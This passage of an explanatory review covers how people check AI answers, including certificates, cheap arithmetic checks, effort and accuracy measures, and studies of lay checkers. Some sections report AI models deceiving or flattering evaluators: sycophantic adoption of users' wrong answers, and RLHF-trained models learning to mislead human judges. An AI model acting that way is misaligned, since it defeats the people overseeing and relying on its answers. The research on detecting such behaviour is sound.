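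An incomplete certificate can still help. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of a maze path would be useful, because only a short stretch would remain to search. For a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is closest, they predict a joint advantage if the system draws the shortest path to all three, but not if it draws only the path to the recommended exit. The checker couldn't use that one path to compare the distances.

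Neither prediction comes with a test, and the second is incomplete. With three paths drawn, the checker can compare their lengths but still has to trust that each is the shortest path to its exit. A system could make the first exit look closest by drawing a needlessly long path to the second.

The system could provide a stronger certificate by writing a number on every square, starting with 0 at the entrance, so that the numbers on any two squares joined by an opening differ by at most 1. Each step then raises the number by at most 1, so no route to an exit can be shorter than the number on that exit. If the system draws a 14-step path to the first exit, and the other two exits are numbered 14 or higher, the first is at least as close as the others. The reader has to check every opening in the maze, so the work again grows with the size of the whole maze. This requires no ingenuity, but it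 could easily take longer than most people are willing to spend.

### Checks that work in one direction

A legal path proves that the maze has a solution, but as Fok and Weld point out, an illegal path doesn't show whether it has one, because a legal path might exist elsewhere. They call this one-sided verifiability. If the AI system answers "no", it has no path to highlight and would need a different certificate, such as an unbroken stretch of wall that separates the entrance from the exit.

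Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, measured how people handle yes-or-no puzzles without a certificate. One puzzle asked whether a route through 20 cities could stay within a given length, with a limit of 40 seconds. Another asked whether some setting of five on-off variables would light every bulb in a display, with a limit of 110 seconds. People spent less time when the answer was "yes", by an estimated 7 seconds on the routes and 35 on the bulbs. One working example is enough to prove a "yes", but proving a "no" requires ruling out every possibility. Among the "yes" puzzles, people answered faster and more accurately when there were more solutions.

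On the bulb puzzle, people were also less accurate when the answer was "yes", wrongly concluding that no setting worked. Franco and colleagues studied solving rather than checking, but checking a "no" given without an explanation takes the same work as solving the puzzle.

Conversely, a failed check can be conclusive while a pass leaves room for doubt. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which show a few worked examples of a rule for transforming coloured grids and ask for the result on a new grid. In some conditions, the model wrote a program for the rule, which a computer could run on the worked examples. A program that failed the examples almost never gave the right answer on the new grid. The model and a search procedure found programs that passed all the examples on 106 puzzles, but the submitted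 answer was still wrong on at least 38 of those puzzles.

The model solved 93 puzzles when it only had to answer, but 68 in the best condition that required a program. Part of this gap may come from the larger number of attempts in the answer-only condition. Even so, a user who insists on a certificate may get fewer right answers but be able to discard many of the wrong ones.

A list can be one-sided too, in that it can confirm an answer but not rule one out. Wei mentions the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", for which a list of famous Dutch players would help. Finding the proposed name on the list completes the check, but a missing name may just mean that the player isn't famous, so the checker has to look further.

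### One wrong sentence, twelve right ones

A single false sentence makes a plot summary inaccurate. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) applied this standard to 96 AI-written summaries of short stories. Three people judged every sentence, and a summary failed if at least two marked the same sentence as unfaithful to the story. Thirty-five summaries failed.

Suppose the film summary has twelve sentences. If one is wrong and the checker takes them in random order, the error turns up after 6.5 sentences on average, or at once if the checker has a good idea of where to look. Confirming that the summary is right always takes all twelve. The chance that all twelve are right is also lower than people might expect. If each sentence has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

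1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.215,

or about 21.5%. Errors in real summaries are probably not independent. A writer who confuses two characters may get four sentences wrong at once, and for the same average number of errors, such clustering leaves more summaries with none. Still, the sum gives a rough idea of scale. For the most accurate of the five models that Kim and colleagues tested in early 2024, readers judged 2.1% of claims unfaithful, leaving aside those with only partial support. At about 23 claims per summary, independent errors at that rate would put at least one false claim in 38% of the summaries.

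The checker's mistakes add up in the same way. Someone who wrongly rejects 2% of true sentences, again independently, will find fault with 21.5% of fully accurate twelve-sentence summaries. It therefore makes sense to recheck any sentence that seems wrong before rejecting the whole summary.

Refuting an individual sentence sometimes takes more work than confirming it. If the summary says that the brother does learn about the letter, one scene is enough to confirm it, but refuting it requires watching the whole film. In a real case described by Kim and colleagues, a summary stated that a character called Patricia confronts another called June. The reader rejected this because Patricia never does, although no page of the novel states that she doesn't. Of the 205 false claims they analysed, about half required indirect reasoning to refute, and the book directly contradicted only 37%.

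Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, put a number on the cost of refuting a claim in a logic puzzle. They define a claim's verification cost as the fewest clues that cannot all hold if the claim is true. A small example shows how this works. Ann, Ben and Cal each own a different pet: a cat, a dog or a fish. The clues are:

1. Ann does not own the dog.
2. Ben owns the fish.

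The claim "Ann owns the dog" has a cost of one, because the first clue contradicts it. "Cal owns the cat" has a cost of two, because it is compatible with either clue alone but not with both. If Cal has the cat and Ben has the fish, Ann is left with the dog, which the first clue rules out. Because claims about the same puzzle can differ in cost, Yang and colleagues treat cost as a property of the claim, not the task.

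They devised the measure to test language models, particularly whether a model adopts a wrong answer when a user insists on it. With extended reasoning switched off, eight models adopted the user's answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue could refute it, and in 48.0% when 12 or 16 clues were necessary. Two of the models were also tested with reasoning at its maximum, and neither adopted the wrong answer on any puzzle. For people, the number of clues needed is only a rough guide to effort. It leaves out the work of finding the right clues, and two clues that combine awkwardly may be harder to use than four that follow in order. It also applies only to refuting false claims, so to confirm that Cal owns the dog, a checker has to refute both alternatives, the cat and the fish.

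### Cheap checks that miss some errors

A checker can sometimes reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. *Implicit Learning of Arithmetic Regularities Is Facilitated by Proximal Contrast* gives the example 225 ÷ 15 = 345, which must be wrong because dividing by 15 cannot make a number bigger. Odd and even numbers provide another shortcut. *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems* describes studies in which people usually rejected 6 × 4 = 23 faster than 6 × 4 = 22, presumably because 23 is odd and the product has to be even. The size of the error also affects how long checking takes. In *Brain-mechanistic responses to varying difficulty levels of approximate solutions to arithmetic problems*, people took 196 milliseconds less to judge medium-sized errors than small ones, but only another 36 milliseconds less for large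 ones.

Casting out nines is an old method that catches many errors these shortcuts miss. The checker adds up the digits of each number, then the digits of the result, until a single digit is left. Take the sum 24427 + 7120 = 31547:

- 24427 gives 2 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 7 = 19, then 1 + 9 = 10, then 1.
- 7120 gives 7 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 10, then 1.
- 31547 gives 3 + 1 + 5 + 4 + 7 = 20, then 2.

Since 1 + 1 = 2, the answer passes. The method works because 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number has the same remainder as the sum of its digits. If the remainders don't match, the answer is wrong. But the method misses every error that is a multiple of 9. For example, the wrong answer 31457 also passes, because it has the same digits as the correct answer in a different order and is off by 90.

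Casting out nines would miss about one in nine random errors, but human errors are not random, and the method catches some kinds better than others. A forgotten carry usually puts the answer off by 10, 100, 1,000 or similar, none of which is a multiple of 9, so the check catches it. It never catches two swapped digits, which are an easy mistake to make when copying. Casting out elevens catches swapped digits if they are next to each other. The checker alternately adds and subtracts the digits from the right, then adds or removes 11s as necessary. The two numbers give 7 and 3, which add up to 10. The correct answer also gives 10, while 31457 gives 8 and fails.

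For a sum this short, casting out nines saves no work, because adding the numbers again is just as quick. It is much more useful for multiplication. The school method for multiplying two ten-digit numbers involves 100 single-digit products and a long addition, but casting out nines requires adding only about 40 digits. According to MathWorld, Abraham Lincoln used it in 1824 to check long multiplication in his exercise book.

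### Checking against a cheaper source

The checker can also save effort by using a substitute for the source. A 700-word synopsis of the film takes about three minutes to read, one-fortieth of the time needed to watch the film. For most sentences in the AI system's summary, the checker can tell fairly quickly whether they match the synopsis.

This shortcut depends on trusting whoever wrote the synopsis. If the synopsis wrongly has the detective fired instead of resigning, the checker will reject a correct sentence. The checker will accept an incorrect sentence only if the synopsis contains the same error. That would be unusual if the summary and synopsis were independent, but an AI system may have drawn on that synopsis and repeated its mistakes, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. The checker must also trust an answer key, which Wei gives as a way to make checking a competition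 problem trivial, though competition organizers have a stronger reason to be accurate than the author of a fan page.

A synopsis also leaves things out. If it doesn't mention the brother reading the letter, he may never read it, or the writer may have thought the scene too minor to include. The omission is therefore weak evidence for the claim "her brother never learns about the letter".

The checker doesn't need to trust the synopsis as much if they use it to find scenes rather than to judge sentences. If it places the resignation at the end, the checker can go straight there and watch the detective hand over the badge. If the synopsis is wrong about where the scene is, the checker will notice that it's missing. This takes a few minutes for each important sentence, but it doesn't help with claims that something never happens, such as the claim that the brother never learns about the letter.

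## How to measure a checker's effort and accuracy

Checking the film summary against a synopsis instead of watching the film probably reduces the time by a larger percentage than the mental effort, because comparing sentences takes more concentration per minute.

### Four measures of effort

Time is the easiest measure to record, and its units are the same for everyone, but it includes waiting and daydreaming. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment with 240 people in which an AI system took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to respond. At least 80% of people noticed the 20-second delay, but the delays had no statistically significant effect on any workload rating.

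People can even spend less time on a task as it gets harder. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) tested young adults on the N-back, a memory task in which letters appear one at a time and people say whether each matches the letter N places earlier. Their average response time rose from 592 milliseconds for the 1-back to 734 for the 3-back, then fell to 640 for the 6-back. Their ratings of mental demand rose throughout, from 6.3 to 18.4 out of 21. Their performance kept getting worse, so some of them had probably started guessing. Someone who gives up on the chemistry answer would also finish quickly, and would look efficient if time were the only measure.

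The ratings came from the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), two researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed this questionnaire in the 1980s, and people fill it in after finishing a task. They rate how demanding and rushed the task was, how hard they worked, how frustrated they felt and how well they did. Their answers depend on memory and on what each person calls hard. The success rating is also a problem in studies of checking. Feeling successful lowers the workload score, so a checker who confidently accepts a wrong answer may report a lighter load than one who is rightly unsure. Reporting the ratings for mental demand and effort separately avoids this.

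Researchers can also count what checkers do, such as how many sources they open. *MUSE* (2026), a study of a data-science tool, logged how often people inspected warnings and asked for verification, as well as time and NASA-TLX scores. Counts don't rely on memory, but they don't show whether someone read a page after opening it. The number of sources can also be a poor measure of effort, since the pizza claim needs none and the film summary needs one source for two hours. Counts also miss the work of deciding what to check. In *U-Lens* (2026), people could make only a limited number of checks on a long AI answer. Even with a tool that helped them choose, they spent about a minute planning each check, plus 2.65 minutes carrying it out.

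The last measure, called effort discounting, is how much extra pay a person wants for doing the harder version of a task. Westbrook and colleagues let people choose between repeating the 1-back for $1 and repeating a harder level for $2. The offer for the 1-back rose each time they chose the harder level and fell each time they chose the 1-back, and each change was half the size of the one before. After six choices, the offer was close to the amount at which the person had no preference. Young adults wanted an extra $1.02 to do the 4-back instead of the 1-back, and older adults wanted an extra $1.60. Every level took the same time, so the extra money wasn't for working longer. A study of checking could offer a similar choice between an hour of checking single scenes and an hour of checking claims about a whole film.

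The price reflects more than effort, though. In *Is it cognitive effort you measure?*, Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues (2023) ran six studies with 663 people and found that those with better working memory demanded slightly less money. They warn that the price may also depend on how much someone cares about money or how boring they find the easy version. The price was quite stable when a small group repeated the task (correlation about 0.80) but was unrelated to two other behavioural measures of effort. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* reports that some people like hard thinking. Westbrook and colleagues' procedure can't show that someone would give up money to do the harder task, so it records that person's price as roughly zero.

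### Time and effort with a chatbot

Two studies from May 2026, by the same Stanford-led team, measured both time and rated effort. The first, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), used 24 tasks that take under five minutes, such as naming an Olympic medallist or finding a spelling error. The researchers randomly assigned 836 people to work alone or with a chatbot, and asked 401 others to predict how long the tasks would take. They excluded wrong and careless answers from the analysis.

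People expected the chatbot to save them 68.5 seconds per task, but completion times with and without it did not differ significantly. On a seven-point scale, rated effort was 0.61 points lower with the chatbot. The correlation between time and rated effort was 0.26, so time accounted for about 7% of the variation in rated effort.

One task, a logic problem, was similar to checking an answer. The chatbot's answers were long and hard to follow, and people spent almost two minutes more reading and processing them than writing prompts. They took 111 seconds longer to finish than people who worked without the chatbot.

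The second publication, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), covers three studies with 2,691 people in total. In one, 600 people predicted how much time and effort a similar set of tasks would take, and 1,001 did the tasks, again with random assignment.

| | Alone | With chatbot | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 s | 43.3 s | 55.7 s |
| Actual time | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |
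| Predicted effort (1–7) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort (1–7) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

The saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant, and the chatbot made people 10 seconds slower on the easier tasks. People predicted their own working time well but thought the chatbot would be twice as fast as it was. They correctly predicted how hard it would be to work with the chatbot but overestimated how hard it would be to work alone.

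In another of the three studies, 498 people could choose whether to use the chatbot, and those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99). This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, since people may turn to a chatbot when they find a task hard.

The two publications share a team, a chatbot and most of their tasks, so they aren't independent evidence, and their participants were doing tasks rather than checking answers. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on time alone, because the chatbot saved hardly any time but the questionnaire did show a difference. A study of checking should record both time and questionnaire responses, and it shouldn't rely on people's predictions of either.

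### Separating skill from a habit of saying yes

Measuring accuracy also takes more than one number. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked a clinician to judge 222 AI-written answers to medical exam questions, 62 sound and 160 flawed. The clinician accepted 57 of the sound answers (92%) and 89 of the flawed ones (56%), and so had some ability to tell them apart. Yet the clinician's overall accuracy was 58%, lower than the 72% that rejecting every answer would have scored.

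The simplest solution is to report the two error rates separately, here 56% false acceptance and 8% false rejection. Signal detection theory goes further and turns them into one number for skill and another for habit. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use it to score how well job candidates check AI work. The theory assumes that every answer strikes the checker as more or less convincing, that sound answers are more convincing on average, and that the checker accepts everything above some threshold. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the averages for sound and flawed answers, in standard deviations. Bias, written *k* here, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If *H* is the share of sound answers accepted and *F* the share of flawed answers accepted, then

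*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *k* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*)).

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the clinician,

*d*′ = z(0.919) − z(0.556) ≈ 1.40 − 0.14 = 1.26

*k* ≈ −½ × (1.40 + 0.14) = −0.77.

A *d*′ of zero would mean no skill, and a negative *k* means a tendency to accept. With the same skill and a neutral threshold, the clinician would have accepted about 74% of the sound answers and 26% of the flawed ones, for an accuracy of 74%. The habit of accepting therefore cost about 16 points. (The formulas break down if a checker accepts all or none of the answers of one kind, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total.)

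Checkers' expectations can change their threshold for accepting an answer. One clinician who helped build the medical dataset agreed with the AI model on 69% of the first 149 questions. Recchia and colleagues then told the clinicians that the model got only 20% of such questions right, and this clinician's agreement fell to 58% on the remaining 170. The other clinicians' agreement stayed at about 54%. Experimenters should therefore tell all checkers the same thing about how many answers are wrong.

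Checkers can also be biased towards rejecting answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. When people's first judgment differed from the AI system's, they switched to its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. The same formulas give a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *k* of about 0.63, which means little skill and a strong tendency to reject. People who had not already formed an opinion might accept more of the AI system's answers.

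### Varying the time allowed

To find out whether effort or knowledge limits a check, a researcher has to estimate how accuracy changes with effort and where it levels off. Lay people and specialists would judge the same mix of right and wrong answers, at several levels of difficulty, with a time budget for each answer, such as 1, 5, 20 or 60 minutes. The researcher would assign the budgets at random, because checkers who chose their own would probably spend longest on the answers that confused them, and extra time might then appear to reduce accuracy.

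| Lay accuracy with more time | Specialist accuracy with more time | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising to a high level | Rises to a high level | The check is limited by effort |
| Levels off low | Rises to a high level | The check is limited by knowledge |
| Levels off low | Levels off low | The evidence is missing or the answer is disputed |

Psychologists have long used time limits like this, though usually for decisions that take less than a second. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, advises using at least three limits, notes that five to eight are common, and recommends a random order so that practice doesn't distort the results. In one experiment he describes, people had between 200 and 700 milliseconds to identify the middle letter in a string such as HHSHH. People with high and low working memory both started near chance and seemed to reach the same peak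 accuracy, but those with low working memory needed more time to reach it. A single time limit could easily have made that group look less capable.

A fitted curve is less reliable beyond the longest time budget tested. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* (Ivanoff, Blagdon and colleagues, 2014) fits a similar curve to *d*′, with an added delay before the rise, but quotes a warning that "no one knows the correct mathematical form". A four-hour budget would help to show whether the GPQA non-experts had a low ceiling on accuracy or were just slow. Around 50 independent judgments would be enough to tell, but they would take 200 hours of work.

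A flat curve might also mean that people stopped trying. Heitz warns that very long deadlines have little or no effect, and someone with an hour to check a chemistry answer may well decide after five minutes. The researcher can pay for accuracy and record how long people work, but regrouping them by that time would undo the random assignment. A better test is to offer a randomly chosen group a much larger bonus for correct answers. If the bonus raises non-specialists' accuracy at the longest time limit, lack of knowledge was not the only thing limiting their accuracy.

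### Answers with known errors

The experiment needs answers already known to be right or wrong. FindTheFlaws has five sets: 319 medical questions, 95 problems mostly from mathematics and science, 191 graduate-level science questions, 648 programming problems, and 452 arguments about law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Experts reviewed the solutions and, for most sets, located or described the errors.

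Researchers can then ask checkers to identify the error as well as give a verdict. The clinician described the same problem as the experts for only 34% of the flawed medical answers scored this way. This figure is approximate because an AI model decided whether the descriptions matched, but the clinician may have correctly rejected some answers for the wrong reason.

Nearly all of this material needs specialist knowledge, so a researcher would have to add tasks where the main difficulty is effort rather than expertise, such as checking Karpinska and colleagues' claims about novels. The official answers are also sometimes doubtful. On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of the two clinicians assigned to the question chose the official answer, and Recchia and colleagues excluded those questions from their results.

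### Difficulty and plausible errors

The people who grade the difficulty of the questions should not be the checkers in the experiment. If "hard" simply means that these checkers did badly, it is no discovery that they did worse on hard questions. Test designers often have a separate group attempt the questions and then fit a curve from item response theory, which Peh and colleagues also use:

P(correct) = *g* + (1 − *g*)/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

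Here θ is a person's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker people, and *g* is again the guessing rate. Guessing multiplies the information each answer gives about ability by 1 − *g*/P(correct). If *g* is 0.5 and a person has a 75% chance of being correct, this factor is one third, so the test needs about three times as many questions as it would without guessing.

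The experiment should vary the length and specialist content of questions separately, because a single difficulty score can hide the distinction it is meant to test. Yu and colleagues' easy sum was 27 + 56, and their difficult one had seven numbers. The longer sum takes more work but no extra knowledge, whereas a harder chemistry question may need knowledge that a lay checker doesn't have.

Harder questions also tend to attract more plausible wrong answers. If lay checkers accept more wrong answers on hard questions, the checking may be harder or the errors may be better disguised. The graduate-level science questions in FindTheFlaws are an extreme case, because Recchia and colleagues asked experts to write flawed solutions that would fool even non-experts who could search the internet and use a calculator. A flat accuracy curve for lay checkers on these questions would partly reflect how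 well the experts had disguised the flaws.

One remedy is to write an obvious and a subtle wrong answer for every question, have a separate group of lay people rate how plausible each one looks, and compare easy and hard questions whose wrong answers got similar ratings. This would show whether difficulty itself matters, but not how often people miss the errors that AI systems make in practice, where difficulty and plausibility probably rise together. The medical answers are better for estimating how often people miss such errors, since the model made them without being asked to, although Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose mostly questions that it got wrong.

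## How well people catch errors as questions get harder

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked people, most of them non-specialists, to check AI answers to questions ranging from three-letter anagrams to graduate-level chemistry.

### Five tasks on one scale

| Task | Easier example (score) | Harder example (score) | Difficulty based on |
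|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24427 + 7120 (35) | A 22-digit number plus a 20-digit one (99) | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | "efe" (18) | "elmtweoascnednkg" (97) | Number of letters |
| City geography | Largest city less than 27 km from Toronto (92) | Largest city less than 39 km from Akil (almost 100) | How little known the city is |
| Science | What light does when it shines through a diamond (37) | Missing reagents in a chemical reaction (almost 100) | People's own ratings |
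| Text transformations | Extract the domain from an email address (39) | List a patient's prescribed drugs alphabetically (65) | Length and amount of editing |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and stand for the percentage of average people expected to fail. To get them, Zhou and colleagues first surveyed people about how hard they found the questions. They then picked a feature of each task that matched these expectations well, such as the number of carries in a sum, and converted it to the common scale with a fitted curve. The sum 24427 + 7120 has one carry and scores 35, while published examples with three and nine carries score 65 and 99. All three fit

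difficulty = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.61 × (carries − 2))),

which puts a sum with only two carries at 50. That seems pessimistic about anyone with a pencil, and Zhou and colleagues themselves advise caution with the scores, especially with small differences.

The scale measures solution difficulty, not verification cost. Few people could unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but most could check the answer "acknowledgements".

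### Which answers people could check

In a second survey, participants marked model outputs as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. An avoidant output doesn't answer the question, for example because the model refuses or goes off topic. Zhou and colleagues looked for a safe range of difficulty, in which models rarely make mistakes and people rarely accept those mistakes. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*, people typically mistook between 10% and 40% of wrong answers for correct ones.

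Anagrams did best because checking one needs no special knowledge and only a few more seconds for a longer word. The main risk is probably that people recognise a real word and don't bother to count its letters. In a later online note, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "myyum" as "mummy", which has one *m* too many and one *y* too few. (The answer was "yummy".)

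Longer sums need no extra knowledge either, but they have more columns to check. People who accept a wrong total have probably checked only part of it. If one digit of a 22-digit total is wrong and the checker tests five digits at random, they will miss the error 77% of the time. Mistakes in the checker's own arithmetic don't explain why people accept wrong totals, because someone who redoes the whole addition and slips will almost always get a different total from the model's and reject the answer, whether or not it is right.

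Errors in text transformations can also be easy to miss without careful checking. One question gives the agenda of a conference and asks for each of its two keynotes to be 15 minutes shorter. The six entries after the first keynote should then start 15 minutes earlier, and the last four 30 minutes earlier. An answer that moves all ten by 15 minutes looks consistent, so a checker has to work through the agenda to see that the last four times are wrong. The question about prescriptions describes a patient and names seven drugs, only three of which belong on the list. A wrong list might be in the correct alphabetical order but include metformin, which once caused him a life-threatening reaction.

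The word "largest" makes the geography questions harder to check. Someone who sees on a map that the proposed city is large and close enough to Toronto still has to rule out a bigger one nearby. Someone working from memory may not know where the city is. Even the Toronto question scored 92, so the task had few questions that people considered easy.

The science questions are multiple choice. When an answer is only a choice, the checker has nothing to trace or compare, so they have to know the answer or work it out themselves. Many of the harder questions come from GPQA, on which skilled non-experts did badly even with web access. Some of the basic questions are awkward to check too. The one about the diamond offers both "make a lot of bright lights shine" and "summon a brilliant wave of colour", and a reasonable checker might accept either.

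### Hard questions without extra suspicion

People could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to them. This is a problem because the models made more errors on hard questions. Suppose 10 of 100 answers to easy questions and 60 of 100 answers to hard ones are wrong, and checkers never reject a correct answer. A checker who catches 70% of the errors at both levels will reject 7 answers to easy questions and 42 to hard ones. A checker who rejects 7 of each will catch only about 12% of the errors on the hard questions.

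Knowing that a question is hard gives a checker reason to doubt the model's answer, since the model may be less accurate on hard questions. But it also makes the checker less confident of doing any better, so some people probably defer to the model.

Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concludes in the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision "is not the solution". This goes further than the results, since people could check answers to anagrams and easy sums well enough, but it describes the other three tasks more accurately.

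The models in the study date from 2020 to 2023, and their error rates are long out of date. The finding about the checkers is more likely to last, because how people treat an answer they can't easily check has probably changed much less. By late 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the checking survey with newer models. The online note covers four models from 2024, but it only gives examples of their answers and involves no new checkers. In one example, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but failed on "myyum", so a model's best work can be a poor guide to how it handles easier questions. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a similar case from a Japanese quiz, in which GPT-4o often answered "torch" instead of "lantern" to a question that 67% of people got right.

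### Equally hard questions with more convincing errors

Errors can become harder to catch even when the questions stay the same. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge answers that a model gave before and after it was trained to win human approval. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with the model arguing for one of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

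| | Error rate before | Error rate after | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgments of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Less effort doesn't explain the change. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Yet the readers' worst error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

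A person can read about 750 words in three minutes, but the passages were several thousand words long. The evaluators therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and trying harder in the same three minutes could hardly have changed that.

The size of an error also affects how often people catch it, even when they are experts. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some with planted errors. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. How well a checker catches blatant errors is therefore a poor guide to how many subtle ones they miss.

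### Seven minutes with a chatbot

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that gave people more time. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, the same subjects as one of the sets in FindTheFlaws. Each had two possible answers. The participants knew that the AI system was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. They spent about seven minutes on each question. The researchers had chosen each person's questions so that a model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of the four correctly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the model's direct answers would have given them 75%.

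The shortfall arose because people failed to correct many of the model's wrong answers and also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly. The direct answer was wrong in 192 of the 768 judgments, and people reached the right answer in 72 of those. To finish at 71% overall, they must also have been wrong in about 100 judgments where the direct answer was right.

Some of the 72 rescues had little to do with checking. In 20, the chatbot supported the right answer this time. In 40, people got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. In four of the other 12, the person seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant.

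People also moved towards the model's direct answer when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. The average shift was equivalent to going from 50% to 69% confidence in a wrong answer and from 50% to 82% in a right one. Half the participants had read AI-written arguments for both options before the conversation. They were more accurate than the others when the direct answer was wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and the arguments brought no significant improvement overall.

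### Twenty minutes of research

In the second experiment, which took much more effort, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 per question. For every question, the freelancers estimated the probability that each option was correct, read an answer from GPT-4 and made a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and made a final estimate. The research took roughly 1,700 hours in total. Half the participants, chosen at random, also received six AI-written questions to guide their research.

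GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. After their research, the participants without guidance were right on 74% and those with guidance on 73%. Neither group did better than it would have by copying GPT-4's answers.

The research itself did help. A separate group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also reached 73%, on questions that lay people answer only slightly better than chance without help. Combining research with GPT-4's answers, which were 75% accurate, improves accuracy only if the checker knows when to overrule the model. If the two disagree and the checker can't tell which is more reliable on that question, following either gives about the same accuracy as before.

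The scores suggest that most people rarely departed from GPT-4's answers. Among those who saw the answers without guidance, the standard deviation was only 4 percentage points. If each answer had independently had a 74% chance of being right, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6 points. Copying the same answers would make people's scores more alike. The ten people who worked without GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 12 points. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and another two scored 50% and 58%. These extremes are only suggestive because the group was so small.

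After researching a question, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so they had some ability to tell the difference. Because GPT-4 was right three times out of four, the overall rise in confidence moved people towards the truth on average. The same rise would have misled them on average if the model had usually been wrong.

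Many participants wrote that they came to trust the AI system's answer more because they had found nothing against it. One, who had accepted a wrong answer about evidence law, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Finding nothing is sometimes good evidence. Suppose a checker starts out 75% confident in an answer, and research never turns up a false objection to a right one. If the research would expose a wrong answer half the time, then finding no objection should raise confidence to

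0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86.

If the check would expose a wrong answer only one time in ten, confidence should rise only to 0.77. A layperson who spends 20 minutes looking into the law of evidence is probably closer to this case.

Confidence in wrong answers should still fall on average. In the first case, confidence drops to zero for half of the wrong answers and rises to 0.86 for the other half, for an average of 0.43. In the second, the average is 0.69. Both are below the starting point of 0.75, because the drops for errors people find outweigh the small increases for those they miss. An average rise therefore suggests that people gave too much weight to finding no error. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, so a few misleading topics could have strongly influenced the result.

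The guidance may have sent people in unhelpful directions. When GPT-4 was wrong, specialists thought only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first wave of 67 people, those with guidance did slightly worse (72% against 74%). In the second wave of 39 people, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, there was no significant difference (75% against 74%). Confidence in wrong answers rose in both waves, despite the payments in the second.

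### When more effort doesn't bring more accuracy

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That probably explains part of it. But at least one participant described looking for disagreements between the research and the AI system, as a sign that the answer might be wrong, and found none. Lack of knowledge would explain this just as well, because a person can look for contradictions in good faith and fail to recognise one.

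One of the Lojban questions asks for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differ in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and GPT-4 explains that the first means "cry" and the second "scream". If that were wrong, a dictionary would probably show it. The participant with the evidence-law question had a harder job. They looked up the exceptions to the rule against hearsay and concluded that the evidence met several of them, but a lawyer might know of a further requirement that a layperson would not think to look up.

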